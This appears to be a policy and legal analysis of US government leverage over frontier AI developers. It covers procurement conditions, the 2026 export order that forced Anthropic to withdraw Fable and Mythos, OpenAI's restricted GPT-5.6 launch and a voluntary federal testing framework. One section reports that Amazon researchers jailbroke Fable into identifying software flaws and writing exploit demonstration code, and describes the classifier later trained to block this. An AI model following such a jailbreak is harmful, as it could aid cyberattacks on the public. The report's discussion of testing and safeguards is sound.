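The delivery test is an ordinary product specification. The company-wide test governs sales that don't involve the government, and the release promise gives officials something close to a licensing power in exchange for what may be a small order.

The legal limits depend largely on who writes the condition. Congress can attach almost any term to federal spending, within the limits of the Constitution. A contracting officer acting alone has less discretion, because procurement law lets a civilian agency impose restrictive conditions only as far as it needs them, unless another law authorises more. The delivery test easily meets that standard. An agency could defend the company-wide test if it expected to switch between the developer's models. It would struggle to show that its own work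 requires denying a bank a model that the agency isn't buying.

### The Procurement Act and "economy and efficiency"

Government-wide contract conditions usually come from the President, who relies mainly on the Procurement Act of 1949 (formally the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act). The Act's stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" of federal buying, and another section lets the President prescribe policies he "considers necessary to carry out" the Act. Notice & Comment's *Ninth Circuit Review-Reviewed* explains that presidents of both parties have combined the two provisions to claim the power to impose any contract rule that promotes economy and efficiency.

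The D.C. Circuit accepts that reading. It requires only a "sufficient nexus", or link, between the rule and economical buying, and it may uphold an order that looks likely to raise costs. In 1979 it let President Carter require large contractors to follow his anti-inflation limits on wages and prices, which applied well beyond their government work.

Several other appeals courts allow the President to improve how the government buys, but not how its suppliers operate. Under this narrower reading, the President could combine ten agencies' orders to get a discount on Claude, but could not require Anthropic to give its engineers flu vaccines, even if fewer sick days made Claude cheaper.

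Two of President Biden's orders tested these readings. One, from April 2021, set a $15 minimum wage for contractors' employees. The Fifth Circuit described the other, from September 2021, as requiring contractors to have their "entire workforce" vaccinated against COVID-19, with limited exceptions.

| Appeals court | Order | Ruling on the President's power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Vaccines | Against | Stands |
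| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Vaccines | Against | Stands |
| Sixth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccines | Against | Stands |
| Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Vaccines | For | Vacated as moot |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | For | Stands |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Minimum wage | Against | Apparently stands |
| Fifth Circuit, 2025 | Minimum wage | For | Vacated as moot |

Judges vacate a ruling as moot when the dispute ends before the case does, and the ruling then no longer binds later courts. President Biden withdrew the vaccine order in May 2023, and President Trump withdrew the wage order in March 2025. Two weeks later, the Fifth Circuit vacated its February opinion in *Texas v. Trump* (2025).

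The Labor Department asked the Ninth Circuit to do the same with the court's 2024 wage ruling, according to Law360's *State of Nebraska, et al v. Lori Chavez-DeRemer, et al*. The ruling seems to have survived. A year later, Arnold & Porter's *Federal Contractors Face New Compliance Risks, Litigation Possibilities Under DEI Executive Order* (2026) still treated it as the Ninth Circuit's position, and Judge Lin cited it in her August 2026 judgment on Anthropic.

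The surviving vaccine rulings came at an early stage, when judges had to decide only whether the challengers would probably win. The Tenth Circuit's ruling for the President, which the Supreme Court declined to review in January 2025, came at the same stage, according to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Tenth Circuit Case Challenging President’s Procurement Act* (2025). The Supreme Court has never decided how much power the Procurement Act gives the President.

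The delivery test should be lawful under either reading, since a model that fails in use wastes the government's money. The company-wide test looks a lot like the vaccine mandate. According to Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that the Act doesn't authorise a rule that "simply makes contractors more efficient". A rule about products for private customers has even less to do with government buying. In the D.C. Circuit, officials might succeed by arguing that a developer that tests everything makes fewer costly mistakes.

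To defend the release promise, the government would probably need to argue that a dangerous model on the open market would force agencies to spend more on defending their computers. Even a lenient court might reject that argument, because the saving, though it may well be real, has little to do with how the government buys things. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California, so they could sue in the Ninth Circuit, which has one of the narrowest readings of the law.

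Developers that sell through a middleman have an additional argument. In 1981 the Fourth Circuit stopped the Labor Department from enforcing an anti-discrimination order against Liberty Mutual, an insurer whose customers included federal contractors. Covington's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) points out that nothing in the record showed higher costs to the government. Some later judges have found the ruling unpersuasive. A developer whose model reaches an agency through the middleman Carahsoft could compare itself to the insurer. The agency would then want evidence that the developer's poor testing had cost the agency money.

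A contract condition that only repeats existing law has a better chance of surviving a legal challenge. In October 2026 Judge Adam Abelson refused to block President Trump's order against "racially discriminatory" diversity activities by contractors. He read it as forbidding only intentional discrimination that federal law already prohibits (Wiessner, 2026, *US judge won’t block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly reassured because they thought the decision limited the order to work on the specific contract containing the clause. Abelson's reasoning would give little support to a safety condition, because Congress has not required developers to test frontier models.

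### When a condition restricts speech

Even a condition that Congress has authorised must comply with the Constitution. Under the rule against unconstitutional conditions, the government can't use a benefit such as a contract to make someone give up a constitutional right. Free speech is the right most likely to matter for AI developers.

Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county and publicly criticised its commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing work because of their speech. Judges must weigh that protection against the government's interests as a customer.

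*Umbehr* would help a developer that ran the delivery test as agreed but lost its contract for telling a newspaper that the test was useless. A developer could also publicly oppose the company-wide test or the release promise without automatically forfeiting its existing work. But *Umbehr* wouldn't stop an agency from asking for any of the three conditions, or from buying elsewhere if the developer refused.

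The government benefits from this weighing only when it acts as a customer. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated ending a contract or refusing to award one as a customer's decision. She treated the wider measures against Anthropic as regulation, partly because officials were making an example of the company to influence others. An agency would probably lose the more favourable standard too if it enforced a release promise by telling its other suppliers not to deal with the developer.

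*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) is more helpful to the government. Congress had required universities, as a condition of federal funding, to have their law schools give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the condition because it regulated what the schools did and not what they said, and because Congress could have imposed it directly.

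Running a safety test is also conduct, so the delivery test raises no serious speech problem. If Congress wrote the company-wide test into a statute, *FAIR* would be the government's best precedent, since in that case a university could lose money for programmes unrelated to recruiting. The President could not use *FAIR* to fill a gap in his powers under the Procurement Act.

The developers' best precedent is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Groups that wanted federal money to fight HIV and AIDS had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, holding that the government could decide which messages its programme paid for but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside it.

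The delivery test applies only to the purchase, so the 2013 ruling poses little difficulty for it. The company-wide test applies beyond the purchase, but the ruling concerned speech, and a duty to run tests doesn't make the developer say anything. The developer would have a much stronger case if it also had to announce that its models were dangerous, or train all of them to express the government's opinions. A duty to publish factual test results is harder to classify.

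The outcome for the release promise depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In Anthropic's case, TechNet and other trade groups described the company's model as an "expressive product". The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If judges extended that protection to models, requiring an official's permission before release would resemble censorship before publication, which courts almost never allow. The speech argument is stronger for a developer that publishes a model's weights than for one that sells access to a service. If judges instead treated a model as a machine, *FAIR* would favour the government.

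### Why these conditions seldom reach a court

A legally doubtful clause can stay in contracts for years if nobody with standing challenges it. A prospective bidder can protest the terms as unlawful or too restrictive of competition, at GAO or in the Court of Federal Claims, but it must normally do so before bids are due. If it waits until the contract is awarded, it has normally lost the chance to object. GAO generally doesn't review the terms of other transaction agreements, so a developer would struggle to use this route against the Pentagon's AI awards.

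A successful protest also changes only the purchase in question. In January 2025 Judge Ryan Holte of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for construction companies that objected to a Biden-era requirement for union agreements on large projects. When they later asked him to cover future contracts, he declined, comparing himself to a baseball umpire who calls one pitch at a time and doesn't change the rules, according to Midpage's *MVL USA Inc v. United States*. Another builder had to bring its own case, which produced Holte's *Opinion and Order*.

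A developer that already has a contract can refuse to sign an amendment, but the agency can then terminate the contract for convenience, and courts rarely overturn such terminations.

Big contractors mostly left it to others to challenge Biden's orders in court. The lead plaintiffs were mainly states, and an outdoor adventure company in Colorado brought the Tenth Circuit case. The states could sue partly because they have federal contracts themselves, and they also had political reasons to sue.

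A developer that wants a government contract has to consider whether suing over its terms would antagonize the agency. Suppose a contract would bring the developer $10 million in profit, before subtracting the $3 million cost of complying with a safety condition. A lawsuit costs $1 million and has a 50% chance of removing the condition, so on average it gains the developer $500,000. If suing also creates a 10% chance that the agency chooses another company, the developer loses $850,000 on average from that risk and is better off not suing.

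Judges can reduce that risk. When the Eleventh Circuit narrowed an injunction against the vaccine mandate, it still barred officials from considering whether any bidder complied with the mandate when a plaintiff was competing for the contract, according to Sandberg Phoenix. But the government could again enforce the mandate against companies that hadn't joined the case. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about airing disputes with the Pentagon.

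This silence somewhat helps a government that wants safety conditions, because developers may comply with a clause that a court would reject. The government would be unwise to rely on such compliance for a promise about model releases, because a developer about to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay would have a strong reason to sue, or to break the promise and argue that the government had no power to demand it.

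### Is it legitimate to regulate by contract?

The main objection is that officials use contracts to avoid asking Congress. "The people's representatives in Congress set a minimum wage", Nebraska's attorney general said in *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Victory in Nebraska-Led Challenge to Federal Contractor Minimum*. The announcement also noted that the contractors' wage rule affected employers of a fifth of the US workforce. The adventure company's lawyers warned of a "freestanding power to regulate" any business that deals with the government (quoted in Atkinson, 2025, *Justices Cement Biden’s $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule for Now*).

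Agencies can also set contract rules without the public comments that regulators normally have to consider. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, are suing over how agencies put the 2026 diversity order into contracts, partly for this reason. A new president can easily remove a predecessor's contract rules, as happened with the $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, which lasted less than four years.

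Defenders reply that administrations of both parties have used contractor rules for decades, and that companies are free to turn the work down. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024) presents such rules as a broad and important tool that courts long accepted. Defenders also argue that a customer may insist on a safe product, especially when spending public money, just as an airline can ask for engine tests without an act of Congress.

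That reply fully justifies the delivery test. It partly justifies the company-wide test, because a developer that is careless with its other models may be careless with the government's. It doesn't justify the release promise, which protects the public from a product the government may never buy. Protecting the public this way may be very worthwhile, but an official who can stop a company from selling to anyone should have a law that defines what counts as too dangerous and lets the company appeal.

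The argument from consent is more convincing for a frontier developer, which can afford to refuse, than for a contractor that depends on government work.

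## How model releases were delayed in 2026, and what part contracts played

In June 2026 the US government got two frontier developers to hold models back from the public. The Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the White House's request. Contracts played at most a minor part in either case, and no contract clause is known to have kept a model from the public.

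### Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend software. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

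On Thursday night Amazon, which owns at least a tenth of Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials too. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable down, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to remove both models. The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received an export control order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

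The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. A developer that already verified nationality could have kept serving Americans.

Officials gave more than one account of the danger. Lutnick wrote in the order that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further worry, that someone in China had already gained access to Mythos. These explanations are compatible, since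 a jailbreak matters more if a hostile intelligence service can use it. But one of the rules Lutnick relied on requires a risk of military intelligence use, so his wording may reflect that requirement more than what alarmed officials that Friday.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

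The government objected to Anthropic's attitude as much as to the code. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that he had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites sources who said the government had warned Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the President's new order on AI security. Officials also had only hours to decide, and they couldn't be sure that a trick that worked on simple flaws would fail on serious ones. That was a fair reason to ask for a pause, but a weaker one for an order with no end date, which Anthropic says came without specific details of the concern.

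### The legal basis for the order

Export controls restrict sending controlled technology abroad or giving it to a foreigner inside the United States. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulation on foreign military intelligence.

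Both grounds were legally doubtful. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled item. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner.

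In a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs export controls, later testified that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

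These doubts did not slow the withdrawal. A company that ignores an export order risks criminal penalties, and few would take that risk before a judge had ruled on whether the order was valid.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent process set by statute. It objected that this order followed no such process, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model, since no developer can prevent all jailbreaks.

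### What Anthropic changed to get its models back

Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also mistakenly blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

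Lutnick eased the controls on 26 June by letting over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and users got Fable back the next day, 19 days after losing it.

The new classifier applied to every Fable user, not just those in government. It probably added little safety, because weaker models could already do what it blocks. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

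Anthropic's broader commitments may matter more. It promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for government testing. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

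This resembles BP's settlement after Deepwater Horizon, in which the company regained its eligibility for contracts by changing how it operated. But BP's agreement had 45 pages of terms and an independent auditor. The specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain secret, and Lutnick's letter doesn't promise Anthropic a hearing before he reimposes the controls.

### Whether contracts put pressure on Anthropic

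Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Whatever officials' motives, they had little contract money left to use as leverage. The Pentagon had already cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and the roughly half a billion dollars the company had expected from the public sector in 2026 was about 1% of its annualised revenue in May.

The withdrawal could easily have cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon's business was worth. At its May run rate of $47 billion, Anthropic would take in about $2.4 billion in 19 days. If Fable had added a tenth to those sales, losing it for that long would have cost about $245 million, more than the $200 million ceiling on the cancelled award.

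Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that Anthropic cooperated partly because it still relies heavily on federal contracts, but these figures don't support that claim. His other explanation is more convincing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products the government could switch off.

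The events of 12 June are better evidence of the part contracts played than anyone's account of motives. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and it refused even though federal agencies were among its customers. It complied within five hours of receiving a legal order.

The Pentagon dispute may still have made the two sides trust each other less. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, told Breaking Defense that the export order and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic rested on different laws, but that each side might use the order in the existing lawsuits. The government could cite it as evidence that Anthropic was risky, and Anthropic could cite it as evidence that officials were singling the company out.

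Being a customer did affect what the government wanted. In the spring, the White House reportedly opposed wider access to Mythos partly because extra demand might strain the government's own use of it. The claim is third-hand, from the Wall Street Journal through Claw Times, so it deserves caution, but it is consistent with the June letter, which put federal agencies among the first users to get Mythos back. A government that depends on a scarce model has selfish reasons to keep its own access and to delay other people's.

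### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was planning an open launch of GPT-5.6 when the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked it to start with a small group of partners. The offices cited security concerns and were still building a process for testing new models. No law required OpenAI to agree to the request, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

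About 20 companies got preview access to GPT 5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' names with the government, but Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI met with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

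There is no public sign that OpenAI had to change GPT-5.6 to win approval. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes the launch statement, which says OpenAI had already strengthened the model's protections and spent several weeks attacking them itself. The delay gave officials time to test the model and may have given the chosen partners a head start in repairing their own software. A head start is useful if attackers will soon have the same model, but 13 days is a short time to find and fix flaws in a system such as a power grid.

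Altman told staff on 24 June that agreeing was the best way to a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. Fable had been offline for 12 days by then, and nobody outside the talks knew when it would return. An official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI had good reason to prefer a short preview to the risk of a sudden shutdown after launch, when customers would already have built the model into their products.

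Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that OpenAI had noticed both the export order against Anthropic and Anthropic's treatment over its Pentagon contract. That is plausible, and by June OpenAI had more to lose at the Pentagon than Anthropic did, including its classified work. But there is no public evidence that officials mentioned OpenAI's contracts or future sales, and the export order is enough to explain OpenAI's decision.

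### The voluntary framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, before either case. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
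2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model on 2 September or in November. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days, and A&O Shearman describes the shorter period as a compromise between national security officials and opponents of regulation.

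The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. Just Security adds that the President could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order cites none. Ten days later, Lutnick's export order made the framework look much less voluntary. One person familiar with the events described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

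CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had begun deciding which companies could get early access to the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true if developers wait until officials stop objecting.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Keeping the tests classified is defensible, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. Secret procedures are harder to justify, because a developer's customers can't plan for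 a delay if they don't know what triggers it.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

The testing agreements are older than the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes the earlier agreements as voluntary. They let government researchers evaluate models before release and are separate from any agency's decision to buy.

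An agreement to test a model can help find problems, but it doesn't delay the release by itself. The government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Anthropic released the model on schedule. The testing also didn't prevent Anthropic from losing the model three days later. CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 mattered because OpenAI had already agreed to wait for the government's approval.

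### Is taking part a condition of federal sales?

The June order doesn't make eligibility for federal contracts depend on joining the framework, and GSA's AI clause, finished in September, has no reported requirement to join. The order directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and others get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could bring developers some sales, but the order doesn't reserve them for companies that join.

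Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether developers get enough in return for giving early access. Legal commentary on Mondaq suggests participation may be nearly mandatory anyway, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. A company could face either risk even if it sold nothing to the government.

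An unwritten condition would be hard to detect. All four frontier developers with GSA deals also have testing agreements with CAISI, so none of them can show whether refusing an agreement would hurt sales. The secret framework might also contain a purchasing term, but a secret condition would be a poor way to influence companies that hadn't seen it.

The government could write an explicit condition into its contracts. Requiring early access only to models that agencies plan to buy would be much easier to defend in court than requiring the developer to put every new model through the framework.

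### Why the Defense Production Act is a poor tool for delay

In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against Anthropic. Amodei said publicly at the time that the Pentagon wanted to use it to force the company to remove its safeguards. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead, so no court decided whether the Act could be used this way.

The Act lets the President give priority to orders for national defence. A company must normally accept a priority order and, if it can't fill all its orders on time, fill that one first. Suppose Anthropic had enough computers for ten large customers and the Pentagon needed a fifth of them. A priority order could make Anthropic serve the Pentagon first, even if two banks had to wait. The Act would protect Anthropic from having to pay the banks damages for the delay.

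Priority orders work best for things a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that it had never sold a version of Claude without the two limits. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same software under a different contract. That reply is reasonable if only the contract has to change, but it fails if Anthropic would have to retrain Claude.

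A priority order also sets which customer a supplier must serve first, but doesn't require the supplier to withhold a product from everyone. It could delay a public release as a side effect if the government's order used up the developer's computers. The Act's separate power to allocate materials and services is closer to a power to block a release, because officials can use it to order a company not to do something. But before using these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Congress had shortages in mind, whereas the problem with a dangerous model is that too many people can get it.

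The Act has been more useful for getting information. President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025, so any later priority order depends on a further extension.

### The tools compared

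The table compares these tools with the procurement remedies, counting only delays to a frontier model's availability to the public.

| Tool | Speed | Legal basis | Reach beyond government users | Known delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-work order or termination | Immediate | The contract | None directly | None |
| Debarment | Immediate on notice, then weeks or months to decide | Federal Acquisition Regulation | Some contractors' government work | None |
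| Supply chain exclusion | Days | Sections 3252 and 4713 | Contractors' Pentagon work | None |
| CAISI testing agreement | Depends on the tests | Developer's consent | Fixes may reach the public | None by itself |
| White House request | Days | Developer's consent | Everyone waiting for the model | 13 days (GPT-5.6) |
| Export control order | Hours | Export law, on a disputed reading | Worldwide | 19 days (Fable) |
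| Priority order | Days or weeks | Defense Production Act, if extended | Other customers may have to wait | None |

Procurement remedies mostly have a firmer legal basis than the two tools that held back public releases, but they have little effect on the public. Those two tools are connected, because OpenAI received the White House's request while Anthropic's best models were still offline. If a court agreed with Legion LegalTech that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, the next developer could refuse a White House request at much less risk.

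## Whether conditions set by government buyers change what everyone gets

A procurement clause covers only what a developer sells to the government, but the developer may give every customer the same safer product. If that happened often, a modest federal order could protect the public almost as well as a regulation. Government purchasing rules have sometimes spread through a market this way, though mostly when private customers also had reason to want the change.

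### When one version is cheaper than two

Supplying two versions of a model costs money, because the developer has to test and update both. Giving everyone the safer version can also be expensive if the safeguard annoys private customers, for instance by blocking harmless requests. A developer that cares only about profit gives everyone the safer version when

D + B > L

where D is the cost of keeping a separate government version, B is the extra profit from private customers who want the safeguard, and L is the profit lost from those who don't.

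Suppose a filter for dangerous biology questions costs $2 million a year to maintain for government accounts alone. If applying it to everyone lost Anthropic one private sale in a thousand, that would cost about $81 million a year at the company's October 2026 revenue rate of $81 billion. Anthropic would save money by limiting the filter to the government unless other customers valued it at nearly that much. But if the contract clause required retraining the model, and a second set of weights cost $100 million a year to train, test and run, giving all customers the same version would be cheaper.

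Over time, developers learn to build filters that block fewer harmless requests, which lowers L. A government test can become a standard that private buyers ask for by name, which raises B. For example, a bank that can't write its own test for dangerous biology because it employs no biologists can ask whether a model passed the federal one.

| Mitigation | Cost of limiting it to the government | Would private customers want it? | Likely to spread? |
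|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on questions about pathogens | Low | Few would notice, and some would object | No |
| Logs of an AI agent's actions | Low | Many companies would | Yes, as an option |
| Training that makes an agent harder to hijack | High | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting weights from theft | High if both versions share the same systems | Little direct benefit | Probably |

Frontier developers already run separate government products, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, so they have already paid much of the cost of making a separate version. Adding one more safeguard to that version costs little. A carmaker would need new parts or a new production line to add a safeguard only to the cars it sells to the government.

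Keeping government and public versions separate also protects the public when the government wants a safeguard removed, since ordinary Claude users don't get Claude Gov's looser settings. If a government forced developers to supply one version to everyone, its bad conditions would reach the public along with its good ones.

The public and military versions of a model may now differ more. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if troops depend on it. The military has good reason to avoid unexpected changes during an operation, but a developer that improves the safeguards in its public model may need permission before making the same improvement to the military's version.

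### Federal cars and the 1966 safety law

The US government set safety conditions for its own cars before it regulated everyone else's. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 88-515* (1964), approved on 30 August, required passenger vehicles bought for federal use to meet safety standards written by the General Services Administration (GSA). The library record for the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965) gives the standard's date as 30 June 1965 and its effective date as 28 September 1966. GSA's list had 17 items, including padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages, dual braking systems and impact-absorbing steering columns.

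The government was a minor customer. Americans bought roughly nine million new cars in 1965, so the government would have had to buy about 90,000 to account for 1% of the market.

Much of the equipment reached ordinary drivers anyway. Carmakers made padded dashboards and windscreen washers standard on many 1966 models, which went on sale a year before GSA's standard took effect. General Motors fitted dual brakes and energy-absorbing steering columns to most of its 1967 cars. Carmakers had seen GSA's list by then, and redesigning a steering column just for a few thousand federal cars would have made little sense.

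But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to GSA. Several states had passed seat belt laws, and Congress was holding hearings on car safety. Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry, appeared before Senator Abraham Ribicoff in February 1966, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Carmakers may have added safety equipment more to head off a law than to please GSA.

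U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-563* (1966), dated 9 September 1966, ordered federal safety standards for motor vehicles generally. It came two years after the purchasing law and 19 days before GSA's standard took effect. It required standards for all new domestic and imported vehicles by 31 January 1968, according to an account from the University of Delaware. The first of these applied from January 1968, so GSA's standard was the only one in force for the 1967 model year, though carmakers already knew that general rules were coming. Regulators borrowed heavily from GSA's list when they wrote those first rules, so GSA's work may have helped the public more as a draft of the regulation than as a condition of sale.

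GSA still had trouble getting carmakers to sell to it. According to Walberg (1968), its purchasing commissioner told a Senate subcommittee early that year that the main obstacle was a legal limit of $1,500 on the wholesale price of a sedan. Prices had risen and bids were scarce, so GSA was considering compact cars, possibly including foreign ones. Carmakers evidently didn't need federal orders enough to cut their prices to get them.

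Frontier AI, like this market, has a few large producers for which the government is a small customer. But whether a government condition changes what other customers get depends partly on the kind of mitigation. Changing a model's training for one buyer means building a different product, as changing a car's steering column would. A filter is more like a seat belt, which a factory could install in one customer's cars and leave out of the rest. Most of the safeguards an agency could get quickly are filters.

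### City halls and green buildings

The best statistical evidence that government buyers' conditions spread to other buyers comes from buildings. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard but did not require this of private developers. Most of these policies used LEED, a non-profit group's certification system that awards points for features such as water efficiency and bicycle racks.

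Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener, so private developers there might have built green anyway. To account for this, Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, a sign of concern for the environment. They then compared the two groups' LEED registrations, in which developers declare that they will seek certification, from 2001 to 2008.

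Adopting cities had about 2.1 more private registrations for each year since adoption, on top of an average total of 7.4 over the whole period. The same cities registered about 0.56 more government buildings a year, so each extra public building came with nearly four extra private ones.

Simcoe and Toffel tested several explanations for the policies' effect. The effect was no stronger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the policies worked by making people aware of LEED, because more people there would have wanted such buildings once they knew about them. Nor was it weaker in big cities, where suppliers already faced plenty of competition, as would be expected if the policies worked by lowering existing suppliers' prices.

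The results fit a coordination problem better. Architects and builders were reluctant to train in LEED without customers, and property developers were reluctant to build green without trained architects. City contracts gave the professionals a reason to train. Cities that adopted a policy gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than matched cities did, and those professionals could also work in neighbouring cities. In 80 neighbouring cities with no policy of their own, private registrations rose by about 0.15 a year, or 12% of the average total there.

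The evidence has weak points. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after the policies, the increase was no longer statistically significant in the adopting cities, though it was in the neighbouring cities, which were more numerous. Professionals in neighbouring cities were already getting accredited faster than those in matched cities before the policies began, perhaps because they had heard the policies were coming. The study counts registrations, so it doesn't measure whether the new buildings used less energy.

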